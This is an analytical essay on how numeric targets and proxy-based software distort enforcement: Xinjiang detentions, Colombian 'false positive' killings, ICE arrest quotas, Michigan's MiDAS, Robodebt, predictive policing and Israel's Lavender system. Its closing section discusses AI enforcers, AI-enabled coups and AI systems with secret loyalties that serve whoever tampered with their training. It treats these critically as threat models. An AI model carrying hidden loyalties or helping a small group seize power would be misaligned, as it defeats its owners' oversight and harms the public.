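The government has consistently denied running a system of mass detention. It responded to the Xinjiang Papers by defending its policies and criticising the newspaper that published them. In July 2019 senior officials announced that most of the people in the camps had left, but The New York Times' *China Says It Has Released Most Muslims Held in Camps* (2019) notes that they offered no proof. That December the head of the regional government said that all the trainees had graduated. Officials have never published the total number of people held in the camps, saying that people were always coming and going. According to Zhang, in early 2020 the authorities ordered local security forces to destroy every file on the camps.

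The camps had largely closed by late 2019, according to *Life after prison?* (2026), an analysis by the Xinjiang Victims Database (shahit.biz). But in the campaign that began in 2017, the courts had meanwhile sentenced roughly half a million people to prison for an average of nearly ten years. Zhang estimates that at least half of the people released from camps in his area ended up in prison.

Many prisoners have been due for release since 2022. The database has found more reports of people going home on time than of extended sentences, but there are too few of either to be confident. In early 2025, for example, 8 of the 20 people who completed a course for couriers in Kashgar were former prisoners. The database's deliberately low estimate is that about 171,000 people are still serving sentences in 2026. This estimate covers only Uyghurs from southern Xinjiang and assumes that every release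 is on time. The number should fall to about 119,000 in 2027, as ten-year terms end. Human Rights Watch said in August 2026 that the decade of repression amounted to crimes against humanity.

Much less is known about how the IJOP works today. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, describes it in the present tense as a system that assesses people's risk and prompts detentions. This is weak evidence that it still works as it did, because the leaked documents showing whom it flagged date from 2017 to 2019. Zhang left the police in late 2023, so he cannot say whether the quotas for short detentions continued after that.

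Officials still have quotas for sending rural people to jobs elsewhere. The government calls these transfers voluntary poverty relief, but Zhang says that officials threatened people who refused, kept them at village meetings until two or three in the morning and sent those who kept refusing to short-term detention. Official reports put the total at a record 3.4 million transfers by 2025, involving more than 3 million people. Officials count someone who moves twice in a year as two transfers. Zhang says that officials were struggling to find enough workers, partly because the police had already detained so many people of working age.

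## Two cases in which the effect of a target could be measured: Colombia and the United States

To measure the effect of a target, a researcher needs evidence about the people selected that comes from someone other than the officers, and a place or period in which the pressure to meet the target was weaker. The Soviet and Chinese files contain little of either, but Colombia and the United States come closer to providing both. In Colombia, priests and journalists recorded killings independently of the army. In the United States, a lawsuit forced the immigration service to release a record of each arrest, including whether the person had a criminal conviction.

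The two cases are very different from each other and from mass terror. Colombian soldiers committed a crime under Colombian law when they murdered civilians during a civil war. American officers were enforcing immigration law for an elected government, and the people they arrested could go to court. The cases are comparable only in that superiors wanted a higher number and their subordinates had some choice about whom to count towards it.

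### Rewards for combat kills in Colombia

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in August 2002, promising a harder war against the left-wing guerrillas of the FARC and the ELN. His government expanded the army and rewarded soldiers for killing guerrillas. Some soldiers murdered civilians, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives".

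*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) reports that soldiers could earn rewards of leave, medals, training courses and promotion. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a killing earned 15 days' leave, and that soldiers tried to earn it before important holidays. A sergeant involved in the murders received a trip to the United States for a human rights course, and resumed the killings when he returned.

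A secret army directive of November 2005 also offered money. The payments were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some collected them. It allowed at most 15 rewards for top guerrilla leaders but set no limit for ordinary fighters. Soldiers did not need a superior to approve an operation beforehand, and they could justify a killing with intelligence produced afterwards. It was therefore easiest to pass off a victim as an unknown, low-ranking guerrilla. Soldiers typically chose petty criminals, homeless people and the mentally ill, and they could be careless in staging the bodies, leaving one victim with his boots on the wrong feet.

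The directive cannot explain all the murders. ABColombia's *Macro Caso Case 03* summarises a ruling that soldiers of the Popa Battalion killed 135 people between January 2002 and July 2005 and presented them as combat deaths. That period began before Uribe took office and ended before the directive was issued. According to the Comisión Colombiana de Juristas, a lawyers' organisation, the judges found that institutional incentives and operational pressure had contributed, so informal rewards may have been enough without the directive.

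Some commanders also set quotas. Colonel Borja, who confessed to 57 of the murders, said that his brigade commander set killing goals and wanted the brigade to top the army's ranking. Officers who missed the quota lost their posts. A general who later took over the brigade investigated the killings and dismissed Borja, and the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP) is the tribunal Colombia created under its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC. In 2021 it counted 6,402 victims of "false positive" killings between 2002 and 2008. In April 2026 it raised the total to 7,837 (Dorado Suaza, 2026, *Colombia's JEP increases number of 'false positive' killings to 7,837*). The new count covers 1990 to 2016 and draws on more databases, according to Colombia One's *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives*. Former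 president Uribe objected that it includes years when he was not in office (Panza, 2026, *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*). It does, but the earlier count covers a period almost entirely within his presidency.

The tribunal also produced an outside estimate of precision, which historians of Order 00447 lack. JEP (2025) reviewed a representative sample of 796 deaths that 19 military units on the Caribbean coast had reported as combat results between 2002 and 2008. It found that 604 were unlawful, so at most 24 per cent had been reported correctly. These units may have been worse than the rest of the army, because the tribunal concentrates on the war's worst crimes.

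### Colonels, generals and local courts

Acemoglu and colleagues studied 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. They took their counts of murdered civilians from CINEP, a Jesuit research centre that relies on clergy, local organisations and newspapers. The table gives yearly averages per municipality.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 (rewards in force) | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive incidents | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
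| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Guerrillas and paramilitaries killed by government forces | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

The number of incidents rose thirteenfold while the number of real fighters killed fell. Murdered civilians rose from about 2 per cent to 19 per cent of the deaths in the last two rows. But other things changed at the same time. Peace talks had collapsed, and the guerrillas were withdrawing to more remote areas, which would have made them harder to find.

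Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared places as well as periods. The army grew from about 160,000 soldiers to 430,000 during the decade and ran short of generals, so it put colonels in charge of some brigades. Promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, and a colonel had more to gain from a high body count than a general did.

The second comparison was between stronger and weaker local courts. The study measured weakness by the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial officials. It also added a term to the multitask model for how easily an officer can pass off a dead civilian as a guerrilla. Weak courts make this easier, so they should increase false positives without necessarily increasing real combat kills. If the civilians had died by accident in heavier fighting, real kills should have risen in the same places.

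During the reward years, false positives rose more where colonels led a larger share of the brigades, and more where the courts were weak. Real kills also rose somewhat more where colonels led a larger share, but they did not rise more where the courts were weak, which is evidence against the explanation that the false positives were accidents.

| Hypothetical change, with the rewards still in force | False-positive incidents (750 recorded) | Civilians killed (1,181 recorded) |
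|---|---|---|
| Generals lead every brigade | 52 fewer (7%) | 72 fewer (6%) |
| Every municipality has the lowest level of judicial weakness | 76 fewer (10%) | 112 fewer (9%) |

Neither change would have altered the number of real fighters killed by much more than 2 per cent. The government could apparently have saved these civilians without giving up much militarily.

The stronger incentives also seem to have improved security little. Attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not fall faster where colonels were in charge, and government attacks on armed groups became less common there. The courts in those areas also got worse, perhaps because officers obstructed investigators. In some versions of the analysis of courts, however, those areas were already diverging from the others in 2002.

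The total effect of the rewards may have been much larger than the percentages in the table. If the rewards led both colonels and generals to kill more civilians, the comparison between them measures only the difference between the two increases. The statistical model attributes any nationwide rise to the year in which it happened, so it cannot separate the effect of the rewards on that rise from the effect of other national events.

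### How firm the Colombian estimates are

Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates do not prove causation. The result for colonels is usually smaller and not statistically significant without adjustments for local conditions such as population and poverty, and it shrinks by 30 to 50 per cent if each municipality is allowed its own trend. The result for courts holds up better under these checks. Colonels led less than 1 per cent of brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the comparison for colonels depends mostly on the later years. The data include the place of each killing but not the brigade responsible.

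After 2008, colonels led about 44 per cent of brigades, twice the share in the reward years, yet the killings almost stopped. Inexperience at keeping discipline or hiding murders is therefore probably not the only reason colonels had more false positives.

In 2008 the press revealed that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá. The government then changed the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and created a special unit of prosecutors. Killings of this kind fell, but officers lost the reward and faced a greater risk of prison at about the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more.

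CINEP's cautious counting also limits the study, which includes 1,181 deaths over eleven years, less than a fifth of the 6,402 that the tribunal counted over seven years. If priests and reporters missed more murders where the courts were weakest, the study would understate the protection that courts gave.

### The American arrest target

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the US agency that arrests people inside the country for immigration violations. In May 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior adviser to President Donald Trump, and Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, pressed ICE to make many more arrests, with a goal of 3,000 a day (Gibson and Kight 2025, *Stephen Miller, Noem tell ICE to supercharge immigrant arrests*).

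When courts asked about the figure that summer, the administration denied that it was a quota, according to Techdirt's *Courts Start Asking About The ICE Arrest Quota* (2025). The following March, Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony* (2026) reported that officers had acknowledged quotas under questioning. Techdirt is openly critical of the administration, but it plausibly explains the dispute over the word by pointing out that American courts have usually ruled against arrest quotas. Both statements could be true if Washington set a general goal and local supervisors turned it into numbers for their officers.

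By the summer of 2026 the White House was pressing for at least 2,000 arrests a day. ICE reached that level on four days, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ICE is arresting soaring numbers of immigrants with no criminal record* (2026). Two sources told CNN that on 6 October ICE's leaders verbally ordered agents to aim for 3,000 a day again and added a weekly goal of 19,000, which allows for quieter weekends (Lopez, 2026, *ICE Instructed to Increase Daily Immigrant Arrests to 3,000, Reports CNN*).

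Arrests have stayed far below 3,000 a day. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, counted 491,000 immigration arrests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, or about 1,345 a day, according to CBS News' *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high*. ICE has been under pressure to reach a figure it has not met, unlike the NKVD chiefs, who used up their limits and asked for more.

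### Whom ICE arrested

The Deportation Data Project, a research group, obtained ICE's arrest records through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) uses the records to compare the last six months of Joe Biden's presidency with January 2026.

| Arrests leading to detention | January 2026 compared with the second half of 2024 |
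|---|---|
| All | 4.4 times as many |
| Transfers from jails and prisons | about twice as many |
| Street arrests | 11 times as many |
| People with no conviction | 8.7 times as many |
| People with a nonviolent conviction | about twice as many |
| People with a conviction for a violent crime | 1.4 times as many |

"Street arrests" include arrests at immigration courts and arrests of people who came to ICE offices for routine appointments. Officers do not have to search for somebody who arrives on a known date. Julia Gelatt of the Migration Policy Institute, a think tank, told the Post that pressure for numbers leads officers to arrest whoever is easiest to locate that day.

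Officers arrested 37 per cent more people with violent convictions, whereas the simplest version of the multitask model would predict that they abandoned serious cases. Total arrests rose much faster, so the share of arrested people who had violent convictions fell to less than a third of its earlier level. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the number of people with a criminal history whom ICE detained each day was flat or falling, although the agency's budget had tripled and its staff had more than doubled. The two findings use different measures, but in both, nearly all the growth came from people without convictions.

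A stricter measure counts only people with neither a conviction nor pending charges. They made up 21.9 per cent of arrests in the first three months of Trump's term, and that share later doubled, according to Roll Call (2026). Kocher (2026), in *ICE’s Summer Enforcement Surge Driven by People with No Criminal History*, puts the share at about 47 per cent in June 2026 and just over half in July. Monthly arrests also reached record highs of 42,637 in June and 49,138 in July. During this surge, arrests of people with charges or convictions grew by a little under 20 per cent, while arrests of people with neither more than doubled. The detailed data end in early August, so they do not cover the October order.

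### The administration's explanation and other causes

Noem said in July 2025 that the administration was targeting "the worst of the worst", and officials have repeated the phrase since. DHS told the Post that nobody had audited the arrest data and that nearly 70 per cent of the people ICE arrests have convictions or pending charges. WCBI's *Less than 14% of those arrested by ICE in Trump’s 1st year* cites an internal DHS document that puts the share at nearly 60 per cent for Trump's first year back in office, with violent offences in less than 14 per cent of arrests. DHS also said that everyone arrested had committed a crime by entering the country illegally, but many had entered on valid visas that later expired.

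Officials also say that anyone in the country without legal status is subject to removal (ABC News, 2026). Art Arthur of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours stricter controls, argues that people without criminal records will not leave voluntarily unless they think they might be arrested. The change in who was arrested is therefore slippage if the government mainly wanted to arrest dangerous criminals, but not if it wanted to remove as many people without legal status as possible.

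The target was also only one of several changes. Under Biden, ICE often left people in local jails if they did not meet its enforcement priorities, which the new administration dropped. Congress approved more than $170 billion, which paid for more officers and detention space. The number of detention beds holding people arrested away from the border rose from about 14,000 to 57,000, partly because fewer people were arriving at the border. The government also ended temporary protection for hundreds of thousands of immigrants, many of whom it could easily find. Any of these changes could have raised the share of people without convictions even if there had been no target.

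The timing is some evidence that the target affected whom ICE arrested. In Texas, ICE arrested more than twice as many people with convictions as people without any criminal record from February to May 2025. In June, according to the San Antonio Current, those without a record became the largest group. The demand of late May fits this abrupt shift better than the change in priorities, which dates from the start of Trump's term, or the money, which Congress approved in July. But ICE also began large operations in several cities that June, starting with Los Angeles, and these might have changed the mix of arrests even without a target.

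The Colombian study could compare commanders who had different amounts to gain. An equivalent American study would compare ICE field offices with higher and lower targets, but the administration denies that it set quotas. The arrest records can therefore show precisely how the selection of people to arrest changed, but not how much of that change the target caused.

### Courts and publicity as checks

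In Colombia, local courts seem to have influenced whether soldiers killed civilians. The estimated effect is modest, about 10 per cent, perhaps because even the better courts rarely punished soldiers. The UN investigator cited estimates that as many as 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. After the Soacha scandal and the government's response, false-positive incidents fell by 95 per cent.

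American courts mostly act after an arrest, and release on bond, one of the usual ways out of detention, is now rarely available. Blair and Hausman found that among detainees with no conviction and no earlier removal order, the share freed within 60 days fell from 35 per cent in late 2024 to 7 per cent later. ICE and the immigration appeals board had decided that people who entered without inspection could not get bond, however long they had lived in the country. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department and have to follow the board. Many federal judges, who are not bound by it, have ruled the policy illegal, but only in the cases of detainees who sue. By one count, people were filing more than 100 such suits a day, while ICE was making nearly 1,000 arrests a day. Many other detainees gave up their cases, and voluntary departures increased 28-fold. An officer now has less reason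 to expect that a judge will release a detainee who has a good claim to stay.

Publicity had a larger but temporary effect on arrests. In January 2026 immigration officers killed two American citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. Arrests fell below 30,000 in February, and Trump replaced Noem with Markwayne Mullin, who promised a quieter approach. By July both the number of arrests and the share of those arrested who had no criminal record were the highest yet. The Colombian government had withdrawn its rewards after Soacha, but ICE's leaders returned to the target of 3,000 arrests a day within nine months of the Minneapolis killings.

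## Automated enforcement built on proxies: Michigan, Australia and Gaza

A program that selects people has no career to protect and cannot take a bribe or settle a grudge, so it lacks some of the motives that led NKVD officers and Colombian soldiers to choose the wrong people. But officials still decide what evidence it uses, how much evidence is enough to flag somebody, and what staff do with the result. They may give it a bad proxy, lower the threshold to get more names, or approve whatever it produces.

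Michigan and Australia used such software to administer welfare, where mistakes cost people money. The Israeli military reportedly used it to choose people to kill in the war in Gaza.

### How Michigan's software inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. According to the news site Bridge Michigan, the system cost $47 million, and the agency had laid off 400 employees, a third of its workforce, the year before.

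MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records. Benefits depended on weekly earnings, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. According to the complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the software divided the quarter's wages equally among its weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost his job, the formula would assign him $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so he would appear to have hidden earnings in the eight weeks when he truthfully reported none.

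Even a real overpayment is not fraud unless the claimant intended to deceive, and wage records do not show intent. MiDAS inferred intent from a questionnaire. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in the same lawsuit, claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper, and the agency treated silence as proof of intentional fraud. It treated certain multiple-choice answers the same way, even if the claimant also said that any false information was unintentional.

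Silence was a particularly poor proxy because many of these people had stopped collecting benefits and no longer checked their accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose benefits ended in June 2013, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted online in May 2014. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails without reading them, which was careless but little evidence that she had lied about her job in 2013.

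Nobody seems to have given the agency a quota of fraud cases, but it had reasons to want more. CSG, a consulting company, advised it to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. CSG also suggested removing some of the answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that the overpayment was a mistake. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Legislators took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

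### What Michigan's review found

The state first reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and decided that 93 per cent did not involve fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed.

| How the agency reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Findings upheld |
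|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 6,000 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 12,600 |

The investigators' findings held up better, but this doesn't show how many mistakes the investigators prevented. The agency may have referred a different kind of case to them. According to the court, staff who decided cases used the same decision rules as the software. If those rules counted an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, a person who followed them correctly would repeat the software's mistake.

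Wage averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in an interim batch of cases that staff had handled, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the method, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied wages for each week, which employers often did not do. A reversal could therefore mean that the agency had no proof, rather than that the claimant was innocent. The agency said that most of the people it cleared across the whole review had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud.

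Records that the Detroit Free Press obtained indicate that a problem with importing files also left the system without some of the information it needed, as reported in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

Several people had noticed the errors before the state counted them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice was not followed. In August 2015 staff told the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions switched off. The following month she was still arguing with the Labor Department that no regulation limited their use, according to another opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Claimants sued, and Congressman Sander Levin pressed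 the state to review every case.

The computer records also helped outsiders see how the agency had decided cases, whereas the NKVD's typed confessions had concealed how officers obtained them. In the file of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, the word "batch" appeared beside stages that the system had completed within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness had said that an examiner made those decisions, but the time stamps made that hard to believe.

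The agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that its supervisors were not personally liable, because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law (summarised in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

### Australia's averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar average over a longer period. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpayments from people who had reported too little income while on benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the reported figure was right, sometimes for periods going back to 2010. Anyone who failed to received a demand for repayment.

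Suppose, under simplified, invented rules, that a benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman collects the full benefit for 13 fortnights while she has no work, then finds a job and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13. Her income for the year is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Based on that average, her benefit should have been cut by $450 in each fortnight she collected it, so she appears to owe 13 × $450, or $5,850, when she actually owes nothing.

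The table compares her with two other people who had the same annual income, collected the same benefit for 13 fortnights and reported no earnings in those fortnights.

| When the person worked | Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | True overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after leaving benefits | $0 | $0 | $5,850 |
| Steadily all year | $1,000 | $5,850 | $5,850 |
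| Only while on benefits | $2,000 | $6,500 | $5,850 |

Averaging gives the correct result for the steady worker, slightly undercharges the person who hid the most income and produces a false debt for the honest one. These errors occur because averaging discards the timing of the income, which determines the debt. People with irregular work are more likely than most to need benefits for part of a year, so the method was least accurate for the people it was applied to.

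### Savings targets and a misled watchdog

The pressure for numbers came through the budget. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's extracts from the official inquiry's report, puts the expected savings at $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from matching income records. Officials planned to process about 866,857 possible discrepancies, according to extracts published by Self-Employed Australia, an association of independent workers. Ministers were therefore counting on the savings before anyone had established how many of the people affected owed money.

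The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Its head, Catherine Holmes, criticised the lengths to which officials went to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". She also recommended that departments document the assumptions behind savings forecasts and give the finance department the data to test them.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the warning nor the averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled the social services department while officials were preparing that proposal. It found that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints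 about government, in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who authorised the scheme's development.

The software worked as its designers intended. The failures were among the officials, some of whom hid the method's defects from people who might have stopped it. By the end of 2016 the press had reported inaccurate debts, and the department paused the scheme in January 2017. But in April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed.

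Again, it took a legal challenge to expose the problem. Deanna Amato, one of the people accused of owing money, brought a test case in the Federal Court, according to the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The government later cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. It did not first separate real debts from false ones, so Australia has no equivalent of Michigan's reversal rates.

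### When the police record confirms itself

MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules, whereas predictive policing software is trained on past crime records to direct patrols, which then add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how this can send police back to the same neighborhoods repeatedly, regardless of the true crime rate.

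In a hypothetical case, two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime, and one officer has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime on any day in either. The police used to patrol A more, so their records show 60 crimes there and 40 in B. If the software chooses each day's district in proportion to the records, the officer will spend about 600 of the next 1,000 days in A and 400 in B. He will discover about 60 more crimes in A and 40 in B. The totals are now 120 and 80, still 60 per cent to 40, and the new data seem to confirm that A has more crime. Chance can shift the split in any single run, but the split does not tend to move towards the correct 50 per cent.

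If the districts differ even slightly, the model eventually exaggerates the difference until all the patrols go to one of them. With a 10 per cent chance of discovering a crime in A and 11 per cent in B, they all end up in B. However, if both districts start with 50 recorded crimes, the model's equations imply that one officer would need roughly 4,000 years to make B's total twice A's. The shift is much faster when the crime rates are further apart or when the software discards old records.

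Ensign and colleagues simulated this faster version with data from Oakland, California. They started with 609 recorded drug crimes in one area and 7 in another, although estimated drug use in the second was almost two-thirds as high. An accurate system would have sent 61 per cent of patrols to the first area, but the simulated system eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

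They also propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in A and 10 per cent in B, the software ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 per cent of those in B. In the simulations, this correction brought the patrols close to the right proportions. It assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) adds that it is unclear whether the correction works for software that also uses data such as the weather or the location of bars.

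Later tests had more mixed results. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive software was more accurate and on average less biased than the older practice of sending patrols to known hot spots, but the software's bias grew faster. Both methods had a feedback loop, which in some versions sent too many officers to White neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chapman and colleagues, who scattered invented crimes at random. Hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days, but not when the researchers removed the feedback.

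These are all simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a real trial in Los Angeles to compare days when software chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. But as Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial did not measure where patrols would concentrate after long use, and if the analysts used the same distorted records, both methods could be equally biased. Two of the paper's three authors had also worked on a favourable 2015 study of the PredPol software, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that several of that study's authors had a financial stake in the product.

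Patrols may also prevent crime, which the two-district model ignores. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found that patrols sent by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large American jurisdiction. Fewer crimes in a heavily patrolled district would mean fewer new records, which would weaken the loop. The loop is much less likely to weaken in this way for minor drug offences, which seldom enter the records unless an officer looks for them.

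### Lavender and the demand for targets

Israel began its war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the army was using a system of that name to identify members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His account relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war.

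According to Abraham, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched. These could include sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones, much like the signs of suspicion the IJOP used in Xinjiang. People displaced by a war also change phones and addresses. One source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Including them would have made the software more likely to select civilians with similar habits.

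At its peak, the system marked as many as 37,000 people. An officer told Abraham that this number kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, the software began marking police officers and civil defence workers. Officers also described superiors shouting for more targets, and said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores.

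Abraham reports that the army approved wide use of the lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90 per cent were correct. At that rate, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have had little or no connection with the armed groups. That count excludes bystanders. Another system alerted officers when a marked man had gone home, often to his family. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

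An error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. In a hypothetical case, software scores a population, and commanders lower the threshold to get more names.

| Lowest score accepted | People marked | Real militants among them | Precision | Precision among those just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| 80 | 3,000 | 1,900 | 63% | 50% |
| 70 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 30% | 10% |

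A commander who audited the first 1,000 names and then lowered the threshold to 70 might still believe that nine in ten were correct, when seven in ten were wrong. The software would not have changed. It is unclear whether the army repeated its audit each time it moved the threshold.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The Moscow troika had taken a little under a minute over each case.

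The Israeli military disputes this account. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the military has confirmed that intelligence officers use AI, but says that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. A military spokesperson told Abraham that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate to attack.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The rules could have required an independent examination that officers, under pressure for targets, completed in 20 seconds. Whether Lavender chose the targets or only suggested them also matters less if officers accepted nearly all of its suggestions. The Economist's *Who is in control?* (2024), which calls +972 a left-wing outlet, describes a similar danger of humans who are nominally in control but kill by rote.

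The public evidence for the lowered thresholds and the 10 per cent error rate is still mainly the testimony of these six officers. They are a serious source because they had direct experience, but they may not have seen how other units worked. To check the figures, an outsider would need the list of names, the scores and the later evidence about each person, all of which the army holds.

### Which check catches which error

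A bad proxy is easiest to find by comparing it with a better record. In Michigan and Australia, weekly wage records or payslips could settle most disputes about overpayments, and the people accused sometimes had copies. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. An economist who read Robodebt's rule could have known, without seeing any cases, that it would fail for irregular workers. There is no comparable record of who belongs to an armed group, and a strike may destroy much of the evidence.

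To detect that somebody has lowered a threshold, a reviewer needs a record of each change and a new sample of the people it added. Publishing the rules would not reveal the change. A random sample of the whole list would understate the problem, because it would mix the weak cases with earlier, stronger ones.

Human review can catch both errors if the reviewer has other information and is free to disagree. CSG had advised Michigan to let the software recommend decisions and have examiners make them. But it also proposed that examiners could close a case themselves if they agreed with the software and would need a manager's approval if they disagreed, which would have given those with long queues a good reason to agree.

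Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The agency says trained staff now investigate every case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. The claimants in the *Cahoo* lawsuit alleged that, at least at first, these staff used no more discretion than the software.

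## Would AI enforcers close the gap between ruler and enforcer?

In Michigan, Australia and Gaza, software did part of the selecting, while people set its rules and acted on its results. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions, could do much more of an enforcer's job. It could decide whom to investigate, search the records, write up the case and recommend a punishment. Whether it would follow a ruler's wishes more closely than an NKVD officer did depends on why officers departed from them. Some officers had interests of their own. Others were obedient, but neither they nor the ruler who counted their arrests could tell who was an enemy.

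### Enforcers without careers

A machine has none of the private motives that led officers in Uman to rob prisoners, and no family to protect if its superiors think its numbers are too low. A ruler who finds one reliable officer still needs thousands more, but he can run the same program in every district. Before using it, he can give it an invented suspect, change one detail, such as the suspect's nationality, and see whether its recommendation changes. A human officer would remember the first case and guess that somebody was testing him.

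Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) take this argument furthest in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift as their founders die and successors reinterpret the rules, but software can store a set of goals exactly and correct copying errors, and its owners can restore an earlier version if a later one behaves differently.

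*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses more on cooperation. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people have sometimes refused. If AI can do their work, a small group could seize power without winning them over. Wang Yongzhi was able to release more than 7,000 people from the camps in Yarkand because the party needed somebody to run the county. An AI system in his position would have released nobody unless its designers had given it grounds to refuse an order. Davidson and colleagues want developers to make their systems refuse to help with coups.

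Both arguments assume somebody can give the machine the intended loyalty. Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties, where an AI system serves whoever tampered with its training instead of its official owner. A ruler who replaced his police with software would depend on fewer people, but he would depend heavily on the engineers, whose work he might find even harder to judge than an arrest report.

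### What a loyal machine can learn

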